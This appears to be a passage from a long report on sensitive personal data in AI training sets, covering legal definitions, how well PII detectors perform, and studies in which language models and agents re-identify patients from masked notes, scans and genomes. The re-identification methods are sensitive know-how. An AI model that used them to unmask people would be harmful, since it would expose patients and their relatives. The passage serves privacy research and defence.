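Some lawyers have tried to keep the definition of sensitive data from covering everything by counting ordinary data as sensitive only if someone processes them to learn a sensitive fact. In *The Difficulty of Defining Sensitive Data* (2021), Paul Quinn and Gianclaudio Malgieri favour a definition based mainly on purpose, but would also use context to cover cases where the risk is high whatever the purpose. Under a purpose-based definition, spouses' names would be ordinary data when a payroll office uses them to arrange pensions, but sensitive data when a political campaign uses them to find gay voters.

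This test matches most people's intuitions about the payroll office, but it misses some cases in machine learning. A company that trains a general language model on public posts isn't trying to learn the writers' religion, but its customers can ask the model to guess a stranger's religion, or extract posts that another program could use to guess it. Purposes also change after data are collected, as they did with the Dutch population registers. The CJEU also rejected purpose as the test in its 2023 *Meta* judgment, which held that the ban applies whether or not a company was looking for sensitive information.

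The other way is to ask how reliable the inference is. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences before using them, by explaining why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why they need it, and whether their method is statistically reliable. The proposal regulates the inferences companies draw and does not define which source data are sensitive. But its reliability requirement could also serve as a threshold for treating source data as sensitive, which would cover a partner's name but not a taste in music.

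A threshold also has problems. If it were 50%, the flag in the example above would fall below it, although the people flagged are six times as likely as average to have the trait. Careless companies might benefit, because a program that guesses badly would be easier to defend than one that guesses well. A developer also needs to know the true answers for some of the people in the data to measure reliability, so showing that shopping records do not reveal religion would first require collecting some of the shoppers' religions.

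A draft of the Commission's Digital Omnibus that leaked in November 2025 would have limited most of Article 9's protection to data that directly reveal a listed fact. The Commission left this change out of the bill it published later that month. It would have made datasets much easier to sort, but it would also have put the Grindr users' data outside the ban, since no field stated their orientation.

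### How much of the category collapses

Solove's conclusion depends most on his claim about the law. Without it, the experiments would show only that ordinary data carry a risk, which developers could weigh along with other risks. In Europe the claim is largely correct. The court applies the law to source data as well as to inferences already drawn from them, accepts inferences that are only probable, and disregards whether the company wanted to learn the sensitive facts.

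The most doubtful step is extending these rulings to nearly all personal data. In each case, a single item, such as a partner's name, a medicine or the name of a gay dating app, supported a strong inference without being combined with many weaker clues, such as 170 likes. The rulings do not establish that any clue is enough, however weak, and Datatilsynet's answer about the hotels suggests that at least one regulator thinks some clues are too weak. The court might still extend its reasoning to combinations of weak clues if a case required it, since the wording of its judgments is broader than the facts it was ruling on.

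Some data are therefore fairly clearly sensitive, but a very wide range of other data may or may not be. How much this matters depends on the dataset. A table of boiler repairs with names and dates reveals little about anyone's health or beliefs, so a developer can reasonably call it ordinary personal data. A large collection of social-media posts will contain strong evidence of such facts about many of its authors and weak evidence about nearly everyone else.

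Nora Hale's note is health data, whether or not her bell-ringing reveals her religion. Her parish's bell-ringing rota is harder to label. It lists names, dates and a church tower, which could suggest that the ringers are religious, but some of them probably ring for exercise.

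## Finding personal and sensitive details in text and images

Datasets for training language models and image generators can hold billions of items, too many for people to check by hand, so developers use programs to find the personal and sensitive details in them. If a program misses a detail, the developer may label the item as non-personal and train on it without safeguards.

### Three ways to search a text

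Suppose the clinician's note about Nora Hale reads in full:

> Mrs Hale seen 12 March. Breathless on the tower stairs at St Anne's, where she rings the bells. Sister has the same disease. Tel. 0555 0142.

The oldest method is the pattern rule. A rule for email addresses matches some characters, an @ sign, more characters, a dot and an ending such as "com". Phone numbers are harder to match because many other numbers also have eight digits, so a rule may require a word such as "Tel." nearby. In Nora's note, pattern rules find the phone number and the date but miss everything else, because nothing else has a fixed format.

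Patterns can also match too much. *SurrogateShield* (2026) tested Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines pattern rules with a name recogniser, on 1,124 queries meant for a language model. Only 51% of the items Presidio flagged as birth dates were birth dates, because its rule matches every date.

A name recogniser learns from sentences in which people have marked the names of persons, places and organisations. It gives each word of a new text a label, such as "person" or "none of these", and joins neighbouring words that belong to the same name. Because it uses the surrounding words, it can recognise names that were not in its training sentences. In Nora's note it would probably mark "Hale" and "St Anne's", but it would not mark "rings the bells" or "sister", which are not names.

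Language models use more of the context. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is a small language model adapted to label every word of a text in one pass. Its eight categories are people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. None covers health or religion, so Privacy Filter could mask Nora's name and phone number and still leave her breathlessness and her sister's illness in the text. It can also mask too much. In OpenAI's own example, a project email, it removes a product launch date and a project file number, neither of which describes a person.

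The hospital could instruct a general-purpose language model, in plain words, to mark all health data and anything that might reveal religion. The model would probably mark the breathlessness and the disease, and it might identify the remark about the sister as concerning a second person.

The detail about the bells is harder to judge. Whether it identifies Nora depends on how many people ring at St Anne's and who knows that one of them is ill, and the note contains neither fact. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that this is a general problem with redacting free text, because whether a passage is private often depends on context outside the text, so nobody can write a complete specification of what to remove. An agent with web search might find the ringers' names, but it would then be re-identifying the patient to check whether anyone could.

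### How far people agree on what to mask

Developers need labelled examples to train and test a detector, and people often do the labelling. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022) had twelve law students in Oslo mark up 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each case, students received the introduction, the facts and the name of one person to protect. Software had already marked the more obvious names, dates and numbers.

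The students corrected those marks and added others. They then decided whether each detail was a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier that needed masking, or something that could stay. They also marked anything in the GDPR's special categories. Each case took 22 minutes on average.

The students made the same masking decision for 67% of the details. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report kappa, which is

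(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here observed agreement was 67% and chance agreement was about 39%, so kappa is (0.67 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39), or 0.46.

Pilán and colleagues illustrate the problem with a short passage about a case that John Doe, a British researcher, brought against Sweden on 1 October 2021. Two annotators both mask the name, the case number and the date. One also masks "British", while the other masks "Kingdom of Sweden" and "researcher" instead. Either choice may protect him, because hiding some quasi-identifiers can make the rest harmless. Pilán and colleagues therefore kept each student annotator's answers instead of merging them, and warn against treating every disagreement as a mistake.

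The students' agreement on which details were sensitive was much higher, at 97%, but this was mostly agreement on easy cases, since about 97% of all the details were not sensitive. Kappa was only 0.30, which somewhat understates their agreement because a few disagreements lower kappa steeply when one answer is so common.

One careful reader of Nora's note might mask "St Anne's" and keep the mention of the bells, while another might do the reverse. A program that copied the first reader's choices would score badly if graded against the second's.

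### How detectors score

In 2022 the best model in *Is Your Model Sensitive?* distinguished sentences with sensitive personal content from other sentences with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy was 95.8% for sorting the sensitive sentences into five broad categories and 77.6% for 61 narrow ones. The categories come from a vocabulary that also covers matters such as finances and family, so they are broader than the GDPR's list. Each test item was a single sentence, which can leave out important context. For example, "Sister has the same disease" is health data on its own, but a reader needs the rest of the record to learn which disease.

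Pilán and colleagues set a stricter test, counting a detail as protected only if a program masked every mention of it, since one unmasked name is enough to identify someone. On this test, Presidio protected 46% of direct identifiers. It missed all the court's case numbers, which anyone can look up. A general name recogniser protected 94%, but only because the case numbers happened to fit one of its categories. More than half of what it masked did not need masking.

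A language model trained on the students' decisions did much better. It protected every direct identifier in the test cases and 92% of the quasi-identifiers, and about 84% of what it masked needed masking. Because it was trained and tested on the same kind of document, a hospital could not expect the same results on clinical notes without further training.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five newer or widely used detectors on 1,000 invented documents in 25 languages. The documents contained 51 types of detail. The most sensitive group included religion, health, sexual orientation, criminal offences and dates of birth.

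Recall is the share of real details that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything.

| Detector | Type | F1, all details | Recall, most sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and name recogniser | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | Trained model that looks for types the user names | 0.32 | 0.42 |
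| Privacy Filter | Small language model with eight categories | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | General language model | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General language model | 0.64 | 0.77 |

The general models' advantage was even larger on partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. Presidio found 2% of these, while GPT-4.1 found 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Privacy Filter's 0.57 overstates how well it works, because much of that score came from its broad labels for numbers and accounts, and it still did poorly on details such as religion.

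Vats and colleagues caution that invented text may state sensitive facts more plainly than people do. For example, "Religion: Catholic" is easier to find than a remark about bell-ringing that only hints at the person's religion. Their human checkers confirmed 99.1% of the labels for type of detail, but agreement was low on how sensitive each detail was (kappa = 0.25).

The same tool can score very differently on different tests. OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.96 for Privacy Filter on one benchmark. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) measured 0.59 on the 100 examples that come with the tool, where dates made up 44.5% of the false alarms. In *PIIBench* (2026), Presidio had the best F1 of the systems compared, at only 0.14. PIIBench counts a finding only if both its type and its exact boundaries are right.

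Some of this variation comes from how the test sets are labeled. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, had GPT-5 Mini relabel two test sets under detailed written definitions. In one set, they compared the original and new labels for five kinds of number, including passport and payment-card numbers. Of the examples marked in either version, 59% to 86% were marked only in the original, depending on the kind of number. For example, the original labels mark the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport.

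Two other language models reviewed a sample of these disagreements and agreed with the new labels about 70% of the time, so neither set of labels is fully reliable. Hsu and Berlin's detector had the best recall in 11 of 14 comparisons under the new labels and in 9 of 14 under the old ones.

A published score is therefore a weak guide to how well a detector will do on another dataset. OpenAI reports that training Privacy Filter on a small amount of data from one field raised its F1 score in that field from 0.54 to 0.96. To get a similar improvement, a developer first has to label some of the data by hand, which means settling the questions the law students disagreed on.

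### Judging a detail by its context

A tool that flags every address doesn't distinguish a company's head office from a private home. In *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection*, Telkamp and Hulsebos (2025) tried to correct this for tables in two steps. A language model first uses a column's name and five of its values to predict whether the column holds a type of personal detail, such as addresses. A model then uses the column and the rest of the table to predict whether the column could identify a person in that setting.

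The test of the method used 2,061 hand-labelled columns from 66 tables. Presidio and a commercial Google tool each found just over 60% of the columns that could help identify someone, and only about half of the columns they flagged were correct. In the first step, Qwen3 14B, a model anyone can download, found 97% of the identifying columns, and 57% of those it flagged were correct. The second step raised the share of correct flags to 73% but lowered the share of identifying columns found to 94%. That trade-off is worthwhile if someone has to review each flagged column, though the method still misses 6% of the identifying columns.

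Telkamp and Hulsebos also call data "sensitive" when they are dangerous to publish, even if they describe no individual. A hospital's map coordinates are harmless in most places, but in a conflict zone they could help someone attack the hospital. The coordinates are non-personal data, so a detector of personal details would correctly ignore them. A humanitarian organisation that relied only on the legal labels could publish them.

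A fixed list of data types cannot settle such cases, so the second method uses rules from humanitarian organisations' information-sharing protocols, which set out how sensitive different kinds of data are in a particular country. The program looks up the protocol for the table's country and gives the relevant rules to a language model, which classifies the columns and cites the rules it used. In one example, the model classed the locations of relief suppliers as safe to share, citing a rule that allows sharing facility data at national or regional level unless someone has restricted that data.

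The test used 14 harmless real tables and nine invented dangerous ones that UN specialists had helped make realistic. GPT-4o-mini flagged all nine dangerous tables with or without the rules, but the rules cut the number of harmless tables it flagged from ten to four. Qwen3 8B, a smaller model, also raised fewer false alarms with the rules, but it missed two of the nine dangerous tables after finding all nine without them. These results show that written rules can help, but the test had too few tables to show how often a model would miss a dangerous one in practice.

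### What masked text still gives away

In Wen and Li's experiments, models could often name the person behind an interview after software had masked the names. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, examined a different attacker, who already knows a few facts about someone and wants to learn the rest from a masked record. Their test has four steps:

1. A language model splits the original record into separate claims, such as "the patient smokes".
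2. The attacker receives three of these claims, chosen at random and reworded.
3. A search program looks for the masked record that best fits them.
4. A language model compares that record with the original and scores how much of the original information it contains.

Xin and colleagues applied the test to patient descriptions from American medical exam questions and to real conversations with ChatGPT. Masking with Microsoft's commercial Azure tool left 74% of the information available in both datasets. Unmasked text scored 85% on the same measure, so masking removed about 11 percentage points. The unmasked score was below 100% partly because the search sometimes picks the wrong record.

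Much of the 74% is medical content that the tool is not designed to remove, and the descriptions would be useless for research without it. The share of records that the attacker finds is a better measure of whether masking protects people. With three claims, the search found the right patient description 92% of the time before masking and 79% afterwards. But this attacker had an advantage, because the claims came from the record itself and the right record was certain to be among those searched. Nora's neighbour, who has heard about her illness, might have a similar advantage.

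Rewriting protected the patients better than masking. Xin and colleagues ran three rounds in which GPT-4o guessed eight traits of the person in each record, such as age and occupation, and rewrote the text to hide them. The search then found the right patient description 54% of the time. The rewriting also removed some useful information. A model answered 62% of the exam questions correctly from the rewritten descriptions, compared with 69% from the originals and 44% with no description.

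### Details in pictures

Image datasets from the web usually pair each picture with a caption, and either can contain personal details. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset that has been downloaded more than two million times. It contains 12.8 billion such pairs from websites that a crawler copied between 2014 and 2022. In April 2025, the researchers sampled a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million pairs. They used Presidio and keyword searches to find likely personal details, then checked the matches by eye because many were false.

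A text detector can search a picture only after optical character recognition (OCR) has converted any writing in it to text. Presidio flagged possible names in 1.3 million captions and in the writing inside 3.3 million pictures, so a developer who searched only the captions would miss many of them. The pictures included payment cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and birth certificates.

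The images also included résumés. A keyword search of the OCR text accompanying the captions produced 3,634 downloadable candidates, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. Hong and colleagues matched 168 of these to real people with an online presence, and estimated from this that the full dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. Some résumés disclosed a disability, a religion or a criminal record. The estimate is a minimum, because the search would miss any résumé containing none of the keywords.

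**Metadata.** Cameras can store the time, the place and the owner's name in an image file without showing them in the picture. About 102,000 files in the sample had a location field. Hong and colleagues examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the files with coordinates also contained a full name. Metadata is the easiest problem to fix because a developer can delete these fields from every file without first detecting personal details. CommonPool's download program instead extracts and saves the fields.

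A face detector draws a box around each face, and another program blurs what is inside. CommonPool's makers ran a free detector over the whole dataset, and the download program blurs the boxed faces unless the user turns blurring off. The boxes come with the dataset, so anyone who wants the faces can use the boxes to find them.

Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's commercial detector on 100,000 of the pictures. It reported faces in 1,445 pictures where the free detector had found none. The researchers checked these by eye and confirmed real human faces in 854. The rest were drawings or false alarms. This rate suggests that between 100 and 119 million pictures in the full dataset have human faces but no blurring. The true number may be higher, since the audit could count only faces that Amazon's detector found.

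Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 pixels (20 by 20), so many would be hard to recognise. But some were clear, and 52 of the 854 pictures came with a name. Even when a face is blurred, clothing, surroundings or a caption can still identify the person. CommonPool's makers found that models trained on the blurred pictures could still classify people's race and gender far better than chance.

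**Number plates.** Programs can find and blur number plates much as they do faces. A plate can be personal data, like the vehicle numbers in *Scania*. Presidio flagged possible vehicle numbers in the text in only 133 of the sampled pictures, but Hong and colleagues did not measure how many the tools missed, so the count doesn't show that plates are rare. Even with the plate blurred, a van may have its owner's name and phone number painted on the side.

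**Bystanders.** A face detector can find passers-by as well as the subject of a photograph, which helps people who never agreed to appear in it. But it misses a man seen from behind in a wheelchair, whose neighbours might recognise him from his coat and the street. Captions rarely mention bystanders, so a text search will usually miss them. Documents can also contain other people's details, and some of the résumés gave the contact details of referees or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

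### A small miss rate on a billion items

Suppose one in ten of a developer's billion items contains a personal detail, and the detector misses 1% of those details. One million details then remain in the dataset (100 million × 0.01). If every item contained a personal detail, ten million would remain. The detector will also wrongly flag some of the 900 million items without personal details. If it flags 1% of them, the developer has to check or discard nine million harmless items.

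People cannot make up the difference by reading everything. At ten seconds an item, one person would need about 317 years without a break.

The risk of exposure is also higher for anyone who appears more than once. If a name occurs ten times and the detector has a 1% chance of missing each mention, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. This assumes that the misses are independent, which they often are not, since a detector that misses an unusual name once may miss it every time. When that happens, fewer people are exposed, but more of each person's mentions remain, and those people are more likely to have names or languages that were rare in the detector's training data.

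Many current tools miss more than one per cent. CommonPool's face detector reported faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 pictures and missed them in at least 854 others, or at least 3% of the pictures with faces. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 23% of the most sensitive details in the invented documents. At that rate, 23 million of the 100 million details would remain. A developer can estimate how many details remain by checking a random sample, as Hong and colleagues did, but the sample does not show which unchecked items contain them.

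## Medical records, scans and genetic data

It is easy to tell which of a hospital's files are sensitive, because everything in a patient's record concerns health. Under the GDPR, whether a record counts as sensitive data therefore depends only on whether anyone can identify the patient. Hospitals that want to share records for training concentrate on making patients unidentifiable, and there are two ways to do this under American law.

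### The two routes under HIPAA

HIPAA limits what American hospitals, insurers and their contractors can do with health information that identifies a patient. Once they have de-identified the information, HIPAA no longer restricts its use or publication. HHS, the US health department, says in its guidance that the remaining risk of identifying patients is very small but "not zero" under either of HIPAA's two de-identification methods.

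The first route, Safe Harbor, is a list of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove. It applies to the patient's relatives, employers and household members as well as the patient:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
- dates connected with the patient, except the year, and exact ages over 89
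- phone and fax numbers, email, web and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, licence, vehicle and device numbers
- fingerprints, voice prints and other biometric identifiers
- full-face photographs and comparable images
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS interprets this as clear and direct knowledge, so knowing about re-identification studies isn't enough.

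Under the second route, Expert Determination, someone with statistical expertise examines the data and concludes that there is a very small risk that an anticipated recipient could use it with other reasonably available information to identify a patient. The expert must document the analysis. HHS sets no numerical limit for "very small" and requires no particular method or qualification. The finding has no fixed expiry date, though some experts add one because technology and public information change.

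Safe Harbor relies on a list, as American data-breach laws do, and a program can apply most of it. Expert Determination is closer to the European test because it depends on who will receive the data and what else they can find out.

### Nora's row and note under each route

If Nora Hale were an American patient, Safe Harbor would let the hospital publish her age (47), the first three digits of her ZIP code and her diagnosis. Removing the more precise details makes most patients much harder to identify. HHS cites an estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code uniquely identify about 0.04% of Americans, far fewer than the full birth date and ZIP code do.

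Nora's rare diagnosis undoes much of this protection. Suppose 200,000 people live in her three-digit area, with ages spread evenly from 0 to 77. About 2,564 of them are 47. If her disease affects one person in 10,000 at every age, the chance that no other 47-year-old in the area has it is (1 − 1/10,000)^2,563, or about 77%. She is probably the only one, and Safe Harbor's list doesn't require the hospital to remove a diagnosis because it is rare.

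An expert could replace Nora's age with the band 40–49. About 25,641 people in the area would then fit, and the chance that she is the only one with the disease would fall to about 8%. But the table would be much less useful to a researcher studying how the disease develops with age.

Even when she is the only match, an attacker needs a source that names patients to learn her name. There is no public register of people with lung disease, but patients may disclose the information themselves. Gow, Moffatt and Blackport argue in *Participation in patient support forums* that people with rare diseases make their indirect identifiers readily available, together with their condition, when they look for support online. AI agents can use such traces to identify people. In Wen and Li's interview experiments, agents identified the person in over 88% of cases where that person appeared in a search result.

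The clinician's note is harder to de-identify than the row. After masking under Safe Harbor, it might read:

> Mrs [name] seen [date]. Breathless on the tower stairs at [place], where she rings the bells. Sister has the same disease. Tel. [number].

Even masking "St Anne's" is a judgement call, because a church is not obviously a "geographic subdivision". HHS gives the example of a note containing the isolated words "Newark, NJ", which might be the patient's home or the site of a car accident, and says the hospital may leave them in. The remark about the sister stays because the note doesn't name her. The bell-ringing probably stays too, because many people ring bells, whereas HHS would remove an occupation such as "current President of State University", which fits one person. Together, the remaining details could still identify the patient, since perhaps only one bell-ringer in the county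 has a rare lung disease and a sister who has it too.

An expert could delete both remarks. Deleting the one about the bells would remove little useful information, but the sister's illness is family history, which a doctor or a disease-prediction model might need.

Events can identify patients in the same way. HHS gives the example of a woman who gives birth to an unusually large number of babies at once. If the hospital knows that the press reported the birth, removing the listed identifiers isn't enough to de-identify her record. But hospitals usually don't know what local newspapers have printed about their patients. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of discharge records from Washington State. The records contained no names or street addresses, but they did include ZIP codes, which made them more detailed than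 Safe Harbor allows. Of 81 patients named in news reports, 35 matched exactly one record.

*What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* gives less newsworthy examples, such as a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. Details like this are more common in text than in tables. An attacker who uses them has to know something about a particular patient and can only look for one person at a time. This limits the number of victims, but a curious neighbour could still identify a patient.

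Ordinary details can also identify a patient when combined. Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations*, simulated a doctor who gradually describes a patient to a chatbot. They took 5,000 patients from a database of 133,262 invented ones and revealed up to 11 general facts about each, such as age by decade, marital status, main diagnosis and main medicine. None of these facts was on the Safe Harbor list. By the end, 79.9% of the patients had a combination of facts found in fewer than five records, including their own, and 64.6% had a unique combination. Among patients who fell below five matching records, the median number of facts it took was seven, or four if the rarest came first. These percentages would be lower in the real population of a large state, where more people would share each combination. But the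 simulation used only one main diagnosis and one medicine per patient, and real notes often contain several.

### Identifiers that masking misses

A de-identification program that works well at one hospital may do badly at another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a model that was trained on one collection of clinical notes and found only 39% of the names in nursing notes from elsewhere. Older tools that look names up in dictionaries found 97%.

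Language models can miss local shorthand when removing identifying details from medical notes. Palacios and colleagues tested eight models on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifying details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed 96% of them. TiDE, a system built at Stanford to remove such details, removed 76%, but it ran without the list of each patient's real details that it normally receives. Sonnet's misses included "TCH", the hospital's initials, and the names of its buildings. When the instructions described four such kinds of detail, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61 it had missed.

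The models also removed 414 details that the annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged them all to be identifiers. In the ten notes with the most disagreement, a second round of marking raised the number of marked identifiers from 1,531 to 1,758, so the annotators had originally missed about 13%. The rate is probably lower in the other notes. Even so, a program can score almost perfectly against human marking and still leave in identifiers that the annotators also missed.

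Some of the disagreement is about the law. Palacios and colleagues told the models to remove staff names, but according to HHS a hospital has no explicit duty to remove them.

### Re-identifying patients from masked notes

A program's score for finding identifiers doesn't measure how easily someone could recognise the patient. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* notes that this also depends on how unusual the remaining text is. The only way to find out is to try to identify patients from the masked notes.

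In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) tested whether real notes on heart-failure patients at a New York hospital could be linked back to those patients after identifying details were masked. They trained a program to match each masked note to a patient profile, which could include a birth date, sex and address. After the best of three masking tools had hidden everything it flagged, the program still picked the right patient 9% of the time from a database of several thousand, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing.

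The 9% may partly reflect identifiers that the tool missed, because Morris and colleagues chose notes that contained as many of the profile details as possible. But their program was far from the best possible attacker. It sometimes matched a note to the wrong patient even when the address and birth date were still visible.

A much larger test followed in February 2026. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, used 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, another New York hospital. Their attack had three steps:

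1. A standard tool, Philter, removed the identifiers from the notes.
2. A small language model, trained on some of the masked notes, predicted six facts about the patient behind each new note: sex, borough, type of insurance, whether the area was rich or poor, and the year and month of the note.
3. The attacker searched a database of all the patients for those who fitted the predictions and picked one at random.

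The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. At best, the whole attack had a 0.34% chance of picking the right patient, or about 1 in 290. Guessing the most common answer for each fact had a 0.0091% chance, so the notes made the attacker about 37 times as likely to succeed.

Jiang and colleagues overstate the practical danger when they multiply the 0.34% by America's urban population to estimate that more than 800,000 people are exposed. Their attacker has a complete list of the hospital's patients, which few outsiders could get. An attacker who made 1,000 guesses would be right about three times and couldn't tell which three, so it would be hard to blackmail or expose anyone. Jiang and colleagues reply that real attackers could narrow the list with information from social media, which is plausible, especially for a patient like Nora.

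Their broader argument, which doesn't depend on the 0.34%, is that a note with every listed identifier removed still contains medical facts and incidental ones, such as a hobby, and that both are connected with who the patient is. They tested this by having a model predict the patient's borough, using a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The model scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the masked note and 82.8 from the original note. Masking therefore removed only a small part of the information about where patients lived. A hospital could also delete the hobbies, but the notes wouldn't be worth sharing without the diagnoses.

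Another kind of attack recovers the masked words. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (Charpentier and Lison, 2025) describes a program that searches background documents for relevant passages and then uses a language model to fill each gap. Charpentier and Lison tested it on 298 invented notes about 85 invented patients. A second program then ranked all 85 patients by how likely each was to be the subject of each note.

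| What the attacker has | Masked details recovered exactly | Right patient among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Only the masked note | 18% | 62% |
| Structured patient records | 19% | 62% |
| Those records and the original versions of the other notes | 42% | 78% |
| All of this and the original of the same note | 91% | 99% |

The last row is an upper bound, since someone who already has the original note has little to gain from a masked copy. The third row is more realistic, as it resembles a case where some of a patient's letters have leaked and the attacker wants to understand a masked one.

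The right patient was in the top ten 57% of the time even before the program filled any gaps, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Most of the clues were therefore in the unmasked text. Charpentier and Lison caution that the invented notes may contain artificial patterns that made the right patient easier to find.

These experiments show that masked notes still contain information about identity, but success rates range from 0.34% to 99%, mainly because the attackers start with very different information. The attackers in these three studies didn't search the open web for real patients, whereas Lermen's and Wen and Li's agents searched it for forum users and interview subjects. Such a search may be the more serious threat to patients who have written publicly about their illness.

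### Scans

Kai Packhäuser and colleagues showed in 2022 that a chest X-ray could still be linked to a patient after identifying details, such as handwriting or a metal plate in the collarbone, were cropped or masked. They used a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients to train a network to judge whether two images showed the same person. The network scored 0.994 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they used one X-ray to search for others, the top result was from the same patient more than 99% of the time.

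Because the network doesn't produce a name, an attacker would need an X-ray already labelled with Nora's name, perhaps from an old insurance claim. They could then use the network to find her other images in a public dataset, along with any diagnoses attached to them. Few people have access to such an X-ray, but insurers, employers' clinics and former doctors may.

In 2023, Packhäuser's group published a program that tried to remove this information by warping X-rays slightly, making them harder to match while keeping them useful for diagnosis. It reduced a matching network's score from 0.818 to 0.577, even after the network had trained on warped images. The lower score is close to guessing, but this network was already much weaker than the one from 2022.

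Brain scans can be matched to ordinary photographs because an MRI scan of the head also records the skin. In 2019 Christopher Schwarz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, photographed 84 volunteers and reconstructed their faces from MRI scans. Commercial face-recognition software ranked the correct scan first for 70 of the 84 (83%) and in its top five for 80 (95%). Matching would be harder with thousands of candidates, but an attacker could obtain named photographs much more easily than named X-rays.

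Removing the face from a scan makes the person harder to identify, but doesn't always prevent it. In a 2021 study of 157 volunteers, Schwarz and colleagues found that face-recognition software matched 97% of unaltered scans and still matched 28% to 38% after popular face-removal programs had processed them. A year later they reported that other types of scan also reveal faces. The software matched 78% of CT scans and up to 42% of PET scans, which record the activity of a radioactive tracer and look much less like a face.

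Safe Harbor's list covers "full-face photographs and any comparable images", but HHS doesn't say whether that includes scans that a program can use to rebuild a face. In 2012, a hospital could reasonably have thought it didn't. Schwarz's experiments make that view hard to defend for head scans. The case for treating chest X-rays as comparable images is weaker because they don't resemble photographs of a face, although the list's general item for any unique identifying characteristic might cover them.

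Scans can also reveal sensitive facts that doctors can't see in them. Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from several kinds of image. On the same 0.5-to-1 scale, the networks scored 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms, using images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The team tested whether differences between the groups could explain this, but predictions from body-mass index scored only 0.55, and those from the pattern of diseases 0.61. The networks could still predict race from images filtered until people could no longer recognise them as X-rays.

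William Lotter (2024) found that the way staff take and process an X-ray, including the machine's settings, influenced the networks' predictions of race. Some of the signal may therefore come from differences in how hospitals take X-rays rather than differences in patients' bodies. Whatever the source of the signal, deleting the race column from an X-ray dataset or cropping the images doesn't remove race from the data, and a model trained to find lung disease may learn to detect it unintentionally. Knowing a patient's race also makes the patient easier to identify.

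### Genomes and relatives

A genome is about three billion letters long, and any two people differ at millions of positions, but very few of these are needed to tell people apart. Everyone inherits one copy of each position from each parent, so a position with two equally common variants has three possible combinations, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Two unrelated people match there with probability (1/4)² + (1/2)² + (1/4)² = 0.375. The chance that they match at 30 independent positions is 0.375^30, or about 1 in 6 trillion. Real variants are less evenly split, so in practice somewhat more positions are needed, but these are still a tiny part of the genome.

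A unique genome, like Nora's row, identifies nobody until someone links it to a name, but a relative's name may be enough. In 2018 Californian police identified a serial murderer from decades-old DNA by finding his distant cousins on a genealogy website and working through their family trees. He had never joined the site. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues calculated that year that a database of 1.28 million people would contain a third cousin or closer relative for about 60% of Americans of European descent.

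Links between relatives also widened a 2023 breach at the DNA-testing company 23andMe. Intruders used stolen passwords to enter about 14,000 accounts, then obtained profile information on about 6.9 million people through a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives.

A genome can reveal relatives' health as well as their identity. Suppose Nora has a recessive disease, which a person gets only by inheriting a faulty copy of a gene from each parent. If her parents are healthy, anyone who reads her genome learns that both carry one faulty copy. Each of her children must carry at least one. Any brother or sister had a one in four chance of inheriting the disease and a one in two chance of being a healthy carrier. Nora can consent to sharing her genome for research, but her siblings have no part in that decision, even though it also exposes information about them. If one of them is her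 identical twin, it exposes the twin's entire genome.

Deleting the sensitive part of a record doesn't always hide it. When James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, made his genome public in 2007, he withheld a gene called APOE, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Geneticists pointed out that people usually inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so the DNA on either side of the gap could reveal which version he had. The missing words in a masked note can be inferred from the surrounding text in much the same way.

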